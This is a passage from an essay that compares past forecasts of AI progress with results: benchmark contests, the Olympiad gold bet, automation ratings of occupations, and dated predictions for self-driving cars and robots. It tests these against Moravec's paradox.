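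| Benchmark | Forecast | Best score | Difference (points) | Within the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

Progress in mathematics came earlier than forecast, as the common account says, but progress in perception came roughly on time rather than late. Scores on MMLU, which tests language as well as knowledge, also rose earlier than forecast, although the common account puts language among the late tasks.

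The MATH result depended on when Google released Minerva, the system that scored 50.3%. Minerva appeared on June 30, the day the forecasts came due. It raised the record from 7%, according to Steinhardt (2023) in *AI forecasting two years in*. If Google had published a day later, the best score would have been below the forecast of 12.7%, and the contest would have shown forecasters overestimating progress in mathematics.

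The forecasters expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva's score came almost three years ahead of their schedule. Steinhardt had thought even that schedule seemed aggressive, and wrote in 2021 that he would be impressed by a system that got half the problems right. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

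The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could give on some questions. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026 with no such limit. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by then.

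In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score rose to 69.6%, slightly below his forecast, while progress on MMLU was slightly faster than he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were badly wrong about MMLU again, although they had an extra month of information. Mathematics had been the biggest surprise in the first year, but forecasters who took Minerva into account were not surprised by the second year's result.

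### The Olympiad gold medal

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included a question about a harder mathematical milestone, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or other subjects, such as nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at forecasting mostly geopolitical events. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed.

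By 2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups turned out to have given low probabilities to what AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
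| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Mathematics was again the largest surprise, but reading and general knowledge also improved faster than expected. The superforecasters did particularly badly in the first round, giving only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they missed its release. One participant later cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning "to not underestimate future progress", but the group still underestimated it.

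In November 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly looked for a prediction on which their views differed. They settled on whether an AI could win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad up to 2025. Christiano, who thought AI would improve fairly smoothly and that people could extrapolate from existing trends, gave it about 8%. Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden jumps, gave it at least 16%.

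AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone with no prior opinion about which of them was the better forecaster would now favor Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. That is weak evidence for a whole theory of AI progress, especially since both thought the result unlikely. Christiano's 8% was also close to the tournament experts' 8.6%, so he wasn't unusually pessimistic.

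Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025, and none did. *Hurtling through 2026*, a blog post that grades predictions about AI, reports that every model failed on problem 6, which is usually the hardest, but that several systems got a perfect 42 out of 42 a year later.

After Minerva, the expected wait on Metaculus for an Olympiad gold fell from about ten years to about seven, which put the medal around 2029. It came in 2025, about four years earlier than forecast.

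### The expert panel and Todd's review

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the general public. According to the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has 60 superforecasters and over 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy specialists.

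In a survey conducted between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the results came out.

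That jump is less impressive than it sounds because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the Institute's post pointed out. A score of 33% means five correct answers, and the experts' forecast of 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the best four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The panel's median also leaves out a lot of disagreement, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

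In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed his own forecasts and other people's. He had forecast that AI systems would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected 97% in 2030, so progress was more than three years ahead of his forecast.

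Even people who followed FrontierMath closely could not have inferred this from the results. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that the models of the day could solve less than 70%. Todd's programming forecast was also too low. He expected a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but by his account it was already 53% at the end of 2025.

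Todd attributes his mistakes partly to arithmetic. When a benchmark score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it rather than add a fixed number of points. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Adding another two points gives a forecast of 6% for the next year, but another doubling gives 8%, and the gap widens after that. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one.

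He made a different mistake about research mathematics. He thought AI might do well on hard problems with known answers long before it had new ideas, and gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. These are seven famous problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. Most AI researchers were further off. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, over 1,000 of them gave a median estimate of about 2054 for such a solution. Todd dates AI's first solution of one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, to September 2026, which makes the error of the survey's median estimate −28 years.

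Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over those 18 months. Experts did better but were still too cautious, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when a company leader predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

### Forecasters who were about right, or too optimistic

Not everyone underestimated AI. The AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, ran a survey at the end of 2024 in which 421 people forecast benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

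| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python programs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contest problems | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on an ordinary computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

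The forecast for mathematics was almost exactly right. If people underestimated formal tasks because they misunderstood what is hard for machines, software scores should have exceeded the forecast, since a computer can test whether a program works. Instead, forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, and underestimated them on OSWorld, which involves navigating a computer screen.

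The survey respondents expected fast progress in general, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and that during that time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. People who answered after the announcement therefore had a much easier question than people who answered before it.

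A forecast of a benchmark score is partly a forecast of what companies will publish. For Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well in cybersecurity contests might attract unwelcome attention. Others said the problems looked hard but didn't check how fast scores had been rising.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was even more aggressive. It described AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had both helped write the scenario, raised this estimate to about 75% by July 2026. So forecasts in these years could overestimate AI progress, but only if they were unusually bold.

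Open Philanthropy cites an analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The large underestimates came after language models began improving rapidly, so what looks like a permanent bias may partly reflect a few unusual years.

### What people do with AI

Forecasts about real-world use did not err in a consistent direction either. In the AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date. But if respondents had started from the true figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

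Even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. Todd probably overcorrected. His median forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he now thinks it may be too high.

Forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

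None of these questions measures perception or movement. Revenue depends on prices and customers as well as on what a model can do, and a company can earn a lot from a model that only writes code. A surprise about revenue is therefore very weak evidence about Moravec's paradox.

### Comparing the types of task

The table groups the main benchmark questions by type. "Faster" means AI did better than forecast. For the tournament questions, the table gives the superforecasters' probability first, then the experts'.

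| Type | Question | Forecast | Result | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Much faster |
| Formal | MATH, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | Slightly above the result | 69.6% | About as forecast |
| Formal | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3%; 8.6% chance | Happened | Faster |
| Formal | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Slower |
| Formal | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Faster |
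| Formal | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | As forecast |
| Formal | FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | Much faster |
| Formal | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Faster |
| Language and knowledge | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Faster |
| Language | QuALITY score | 20.1%; 43.5% chance | Happened | Faster |
| Perception | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly faster |
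| Perception | Robust CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slightly slower |
| Computer use | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Faster |
| Manipulation | None | – | – | – |

Progress on formal tasks usually came earlier than forecast, as the common account holds, and the largest forecasting errors were on these tasks. But progress on language also came earlier than forecast. The two perception forecasts were close to the actual results, but both were for the same day in 2022, so they are weak evidence about the years since.

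FrontierMath is the best evidence that the choice of forecaster matters. The AI Digest's respondents predicted 2025 scores almost exactly, while Todd and most of the panel predicted scores that were far too low for 2026. Both groups were forecasting the same kind of mathematics, so its difficulty for people can't explain the difference. Scores rose faster in 2026, which explains some of it, and the respondents' general optimism probably explains some too.

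The rows are also not independent, because a better language model tends to do better at mathematics, programming and exams alike. Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlated with scores on the survey's other benchmarks. Five surprises in one year may therefore all come from one misjudgment of how fast language models would improve.

### Why benchmarks favor checkable tasks

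Eight of the thirteen questions in the table are about formal tasks, because a contest needs a result that everyone accepts and a computer can quickly compare a number with the right answer. MMLU isn't a formal task, but it uses multiple-choice questions so that a computer can grade it with an answer key, which wouldn't work for a robot's cooking.

Forecasters who underestimated all of AI equally could appear to have underestimated only formal tasks. In a hypothetical contest, eighteen questions cover mathematics and programming, and two cover household robots. The forecasters place every milestone three years too late. When the contest ends, a computer grades the eighteen formal answers, but nobody has tested the robots under the agreed conditions. The organizers report that AI did better than expected on eighteen formal tasks. A reader might conclude that AI exceeded the forecasts because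 the tasks were formal, although the robots were just as far ahead of their forecasts.

To rule this out, we would need the same forecasters' errors on physical tasks. The Persuasion Tournament has something similar for physical technology outside AI, where the forecasters were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes a year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the participants didn't underestimate technology of every kind. But the price of hydrogen depends on factories, electricity and subsidies, not on whether a machine can see or use its hands.

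Too few questions about physical tasks have resolved to allow the comparison. Steinhardt's contest and the AI Digest's survey had no questions about robots, and none of the four AI results in the tournament table involves a robot. The expert panel has begun to address physical tasks. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which covers the survey of April and May 2026, mentions robotics among the subjects of recent rounds, and the panel has also forecast the spread of self-driving cars. But most of its scored forecasts so far are about software.

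Videos of robots can't replace those results. Newman points out that a company may show the one success in a hundred attempts, arrange the room to avoid anything the robot can't handle, or edit the film to make the robot look faster. A useful contest would set the objects, time limit and number of attempts in advance, and count the failures. Until enough contests do that, the 2016 survey, which includes forecasts for both laundry and the Putnam, remains a better test of the difference between physical and formal tasks than any of these benchmark contests.

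## Forecasts of which jobs machines would take first

Benchmark contests have rarely included questions about physical work, but economists who forecast which jobs machines will take over have to rate roofers and cooks along with mathematicians and lawyers. Although few of their forecasts have dates, we can check whether machines took on different kinds of work in the order the forecasters expected.

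Several of these economists started from the premise, similar to Moravec's paradox, that people have skills they use easily but can't explain to a programmer. They applied it to legal writing as well as driving, whereas Moravec thought reasoning was much easier to build than perception.

### Tasks that nobody can write rules for

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A task is *non-routine* if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. They credited Simon's 1960 essay with many of their ideas. Their examples fall into four groups:

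| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking and communicating** | Record-keeping, calculation, bank telling | Legal writing, medical diagnosis, persuading, managing |
| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Truck driving, cleaning buildings |

Autor and colleagues expected computers to replace people at routine tasks, make people more productive at non-routine thinking, and make little difference to non-routine manual work. This described the recent past well. From the 1970s on, American workers did less routine work, and the shift was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. But Autor and colleagues were describing the computers of their day. They wrote that non-routine thinking did not "(yet)" lend itself to computers, and gave no date for when that might change.

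In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that a truck driver follows when turning left against oncoming traffic. Frey and Osborne later quoted the passage in *The Future of Employment* (2013). In 2010, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. In *The Second Machine Age*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee still thought *The New Division of Labor* was by far the best work on the subject when it appeared.

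Levy and Murnane explained their reasoning further in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005). A computer can take over a task if someone can put the information into a usable form and if rules can describe what to do with it. Some rules are deductive, such as an airport kiosk's check that a credit card matches a reservation. Others are inductive, meaning that a statistical program estimates them from past cases. Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, used software that estimated from old loans how well fourteen items on an application predicted default. Levy and Murnane thought that neither kind of rule could yet handle the left turn or a convincing legal brief.

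Inductive rules turned out to cover far more than Levy and Murnane expected. They were right that nobody would discover the rules by thinking about them, but this mattered less than they thought because the rules can be estimated from text. A language model is in effect a very large set of such rules, and it can draft a legal brief even though no lawyer has managed to write down how to do it.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) named the underlying idea after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell". Autor's examples of tasks that depend on such unspoken knowledge were developing a hypothesis and organizing a closet. He said computers were often less sophisticated at these than preschool children. He knew that researchers were trying to get around the problem with machines that learn from human examples,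 but he thought the remaining challenges were "immense".

Twelve years later, AI was much further along with mathematics than with housework. Polanyi's paradox applies equally to developing a hypothesis and organizing a closet, so it gives no reason to expect machines to do one before the other. Moravec's paradox and the shortage of robot data both give reasons to expect the hypothesis first.

### How Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations

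Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, thought that large datasets had made the routine-task model out of date. They expected machines to take over legal writing and truck driving soon. In their view, almost any task was already open to automation if enough data existed, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. They turned this idea into a probability for each occupation:

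1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought existing technology could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose only occupations they felt confident about.
2. They took nine O\*NET scores for each occupation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
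3. They trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from the scores. It gives each occupation a number *f*, which is similar for occupations with similar scores, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−f</sup>). If *f* is 0 the probability is 50%, and if *f* is 3 it is about 95%.
4. They applied the classifier to all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labeled.

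Frey and Osborne's best-known finding was that occupations with a probability of automation above 70% employed 47% of American workers. They meant that machines could do these jobs after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take. Even so, people often quoted the figure as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear.

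The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the labeled occupations and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labeled 1 and one labeled 0, it assigned the first a higher probability about 89% of the time. The classifier was therefore good at reproducing the researchers' opinions, but this test can't show whether those opinions were right.

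The classifier's results sometimes differed from the researchers' labels. The researchers had labeled waiters 0, meaning not automatable, but the classifier gave waiters a 94% probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne treated the labels as fallible and wanted the general pattern to correct mistakes. For waiters, though, the classifier may well have replaced a correct label with a wrong answer.

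The table shows some of the ratings, grouped by the kind of work that seems most prominent in each job.

| Kind of work | Rated fairly safe | Rated at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly social | Recreational therapists (0.3%), elementary school teachers (0.4%), nurses (0.9%) | Waiters (94%), telemarketers (99%) |
| Mostly creative or analytical | Lawyers (3.5%), writers (3.8%), application software developers (4.2%), mathematicians (4.7%) | Technical writers (89%), accountants (94%) |
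| Mostly physical | Surgeons (0.4%, with other physicians), electricians (15%) | Laundry workers (71%), truck drivers (79%), roofers (90%), restaurant cooks (96%) |

Frey and Osborne considered perception and manipulation the main challenges for robots, so it is surprising that the safest occupations needed the least dexterity. The average score for manual dexterity was 22 in the low-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group, and finger dexterity was also slightly higher in the high-risk group. Originality was higher in the low-risk group, averaging 51 compared with 32 in the high-risk group, and the scores for persuasion were similar.

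The ratings mostly reflected the creative and social bottlenecks. Surgeons need steady hands, but they also need to deal with patients and solve unusual problems. Roofers need dexterity but less of those other skills, and the classifier put them near the top of the list of jobs at risk of automation.

### Eloundou's ratings for language models

Frey and Osborne found that occupations with better-paid and better-educated workers were safer from automation. Ten years later, in *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite for language models. They called a task *exposed* if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the tasks in the same government database. About 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19%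 had jobs in which at least half were. Exposure was generally higher in better-paid jobs.

The human raters judged every task of mathematicians and writers to be exposed on the broadest measure, which includes software that someone might build around a language model. Dishwashers and short-order cooks had no exposed tasks. Frey and Osborne had given dishwashers a 77% probability of automation and short-order cooks 94%.

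The two studies' results differ partly because Frey and Osborne asked whether any kind of machine could do the whole job, while Eloundou and colleagues asked whether one kind of software could speed up parts of it. A language model can't wash dishes, so the low score Eloundou and colleagues gave dishwashers doesn't indicate how soon robots will do that work. They also had a much easier forecasting problem, because by 2023 they could try a language model on the tasks. Still, they identified the right group of workers for the next few years, which Frey and Osborne mostly failed to do.

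### Which bottlenecks held

Frey and Osborne were right to doubt that engineers would fully solve manipulation within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, robots still couldn't do a laundry worker's job. Like Simon, they saw that engineers can sometimes change the surroundings instead. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought, had put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors to help its robots navigate. Perception was less of an obstacle than they thought, since programs can now identify objects in cluttered photographs. Their high ratings for cooks and roofers look wrong so far, but would have looked better if they had given more weight to their own doubts about manipulation.

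Creative intelligence limited automation much less than Frey and Osborne expected. They argued that producing something new is easy for a computer, but that the hard part is stating what people value clearly enough to put it in a program. Developers didn't have to state what makes a good paragraph or picture, because models could learn it from examples and people's ratings. Levy and Murnane had made the same mistake about legal briefs. Frey and Osborne considered mathematicians safe because their work includes developing new principles, and mathematics has since become one of the things AI does best.

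The clearest evidence on finished creative work comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, product design and video. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Frey and Osborne had given architects a 1.8% probability of being automatable, and commercial designers 3.7%.

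A score of 41.3% also means the agent's work fell short on most projects. Frey and Osborne's claim was about whole occupations, and no machine can yet do everything an architect does. They were wrong about how long creative tasks would resist machines, but they may still prove right about some of the jobs.

Social intelligence is harder to judge. Frey and Osborne argued that it was difficult for machines by noting that no program in the Loebner Prize had convinced the judges that it was human. That evidence is out of date. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time.

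A five-minute chat is a poor test of whether a machine could nurse patients or teach young children, jobs that Frey and Osborne rated among the safest. Those jobs require someone to be in the room, and often to lift or restrain people. Parents and patients may also prefer a human even if a machine is just as good. The *Remote Labor Index* provides little evidence about these jobs because it leaves out projects that depend on talking with the client, such as tutoring. Machines have largely overcome the bottleneck for conversation, but there is little evidence on whether they have done so for care.

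Machines have followed Moravec's order more closely than Frey and Osborne's. They took on abstract and creative work first, while roofing and cooking remained human work. This supports Moravec's order more than his explanation for it, because machines also had far more examples of writing and design to learn from.

### Doing a task and losing a job

A machine that can do a task doesn't necessarily eliminate the job. Autor and colleagues gave the example of cash machines, which took over much of bank tellers' work even though the machines couldn't verify a signature or chat while counting the money. Tellers still had other things to do. If searching old cases becomes cheap, a lawyer's judgment about what to do with them may even become more valuable.

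Suppose a firm's ten designers each spend 40% of their time on drawings, and a machine takes over all the drawing. The firm now needs only six designers for the same amount of work. If lower prices lead customers to order twice as much, it needs twelve. If orders rise by only 20%, it needs about seven. The machine can do the same things in both cases, so a forecast of employment also has to forecast demand.

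Employers may also have reasons not to use a machine that works. Frey and Osborne pointed out that in the eighteenth century only Britain mechanized cotton production at first, because British wages were unusually high compared with the cost of machines. Regulation and public opposition can also delay adoption. In trucking, a study excerpted on the website For Work / Against Work argues that long-haul driving will be much easier to automate than short-haul driving, which employs most truck drivers. Trucks that drive themselves on the highway could therefore leave most truck-driving jobs intact.

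AI had not had a large effect on total employment by the end of 2025. However, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by more than a tenth in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations hadn't seen a similar fall. AI may be the cause, but technology companies had also cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. If AI is responsible, it is affecting young programmers before cooks, the reverse of what Frey and Osborne's ratings implied.

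## Forecasts for self-driving cars and robots

Driving takes perception and movement, so the common account of Moravec's paradox implies that driverless cars should have arrived later than forecast. Throughout the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies announced many dates by which their cars would be ready, and these can be checked. There are far fewer forecasts for household robots, and many of those are Moravec's own.

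### What the companies promised

In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said the company's driverless car would be on the market by 2018. Driverless Future's online list, *Autonomous car forecasts*, has more than two dozen similar forecasts made from 2012 to 2017, many of them for around 2020. Carlos Ghosn of Nissan predicted 2020. Mark Fields of Ford promised cars without steering wheels or pedals for taxi fleets by 2021. In October 2017 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said fully autonomous cars would take no more than four years.

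The predicted arrival of self-driving cars tended to stay about five years away. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* pointed out that Google's Sergey Brin had predicted them within five years in 2012, Elon Musk of Tesla had said much the same in 2014, and Google had said it again in 2015. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, expected commercial use to begin between 2017 and 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *The move to a driverless future* (2015). Later that year he told reporters it would take about four years, by which time his 12-year-old son would be 16, the age at which Californians can get a driver's license. His goal was for the boy never to need one, Fortune (2015) reported.

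Some people outside the car companies were more cautious. Robert Hartwig, who headed an insurance institute, said in 2013 that truly autonomous cars were 15 to 20 years away. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at Duke, predicted that a car would drive itself "under all conditions, period" sometime between 2032 and 2047.

Cummings and Ford were forecasting different things. On the car industry's scale, a *level 4* car needs no human driver but works only in certain places or conditions, while a *level 5* car can drive anywhere. Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* sets out what each forecaster meant. Ford meant level 4, in the parts of major cities where it had detailed 3D maps. Toyota's 2020 date was only for cars that could change lanes and get on and off the highway. Nissan was more ambitious and said its cars would cope with city traffic without such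 maps.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates for individual cities add up to more than 3,600 cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California alone, Waymo gave 1.5 million driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

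Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That works out to about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, warns that the result depends on the method of comparison. But an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). California's regulator has a higher figure, 6.0 collisions per million miles, because it counts any contact, however minor.

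Nobody offers a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can, and robotaxis still operate only inside fixed zones. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas in October (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026), but riders still can't go beyond the edge of the map. Service in a new city starts with mapping and with specialist drivers at the wheel, as Waymo planned for Germany (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026.

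### Errors under two definitions

The table uses 2024 as the year self-driving cars arrived, defined as when anyone could hail a driverless taxi in parts of several cities. Waymo had such a service in three cities by the end of that year. The stricter milestone of a car that can drive anywhere is still unmet. Where a forecaster gave a range, the table uses the latest date.

| Forecast | Date given | Error: several cities (years) | Error: anywhere (years) |
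|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google, 2012 | 2018 | +6 | More than +8 |
| Justin Rattner, Intel, 2012 | 2022 | +2 | More than +4 |
| Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | 2020 | +4 | More than +6 |
| Hartwig, insurance institute, 2013 | 2032 | −8 | Not yet due |
| Dieter Zetsche, Daimler, 2014 | 2025 | −1 | More than +1 |
| Urmson, Google, January 2015 | 2020 | +4 | More than +6 |
| Musk, Tesla, 2015, including time for approval | 2021 | +3 | More than +5 |
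| Fields, Ford, 2016 | 2021 | +3 | More than +5 |
| Huang, Nvidia, 2017 | 2021 | +3 | More than +5 |

Under the first definition, the typical forecast was three years too early, and two were too late. Under the second, every forecast that has come due was too early, and the errors are still growing. An even looser definition would count driverless service in a single suburb. Waymo opened such a service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, so by that definition Ghosn's forecast was exactly right and Fields's was a year too late.

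Neither definition fits every row. Ford's forecast was for a limited service, so +3 is the fair score. Nissan's is closer to the second definition, because its cars were supposed to drive without detailed maps. Several forecasts were also for cars that ordinary people could buy, and a taxi service doesn't fulfill those.

These errors are small next to the ones from the 1950s and 1960s, partly because the forecasts looked only a few years ahead. Brin allowed six years, and driverless taxis in several cities took 12, twice as long. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for a chess champion, and it took 40, four times as long. By this ratio the driving forecast was better than the chess forecast, contrary to the common account. If the milestone is driving anywhere, more than 2.3 times the period Brin allowed has already passed, and the ratio could end up as bad as Simon and Newell's.

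### Brooks's scorecards

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. He made them because he saw "an immense amount of hype" and thought it was leading people to expect truck driving and all manual labor to disappear soon (Brooks 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). Most of the predictions are that something will happen no earlier than a given year. The statuses below are based on Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, with the Waymo entries updated.

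| Prediction | No earlier than | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 14 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | No |
| Lab demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a van into a house | 2025 | None by January 2026 |
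| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None by January 2026 |
| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | 2028 | Demonstrations of single tasks only |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Very slow progress |

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. That is fair for robots. However, a "no earlier than" prediction, like Dreyfus's "never", can be wrong only if the event happens sooner than predicted.

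Only the first prediction in the table looks wrong. Brooks concedes that Waymo has a service that "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years before the date he predicted. He doesn't count it as driverless, because a remote human can advise the cars when they get stuck. He says that, by the same standard, none of the 18 forecasts by car and technology executives due by the end of 2025 has come true, even late.

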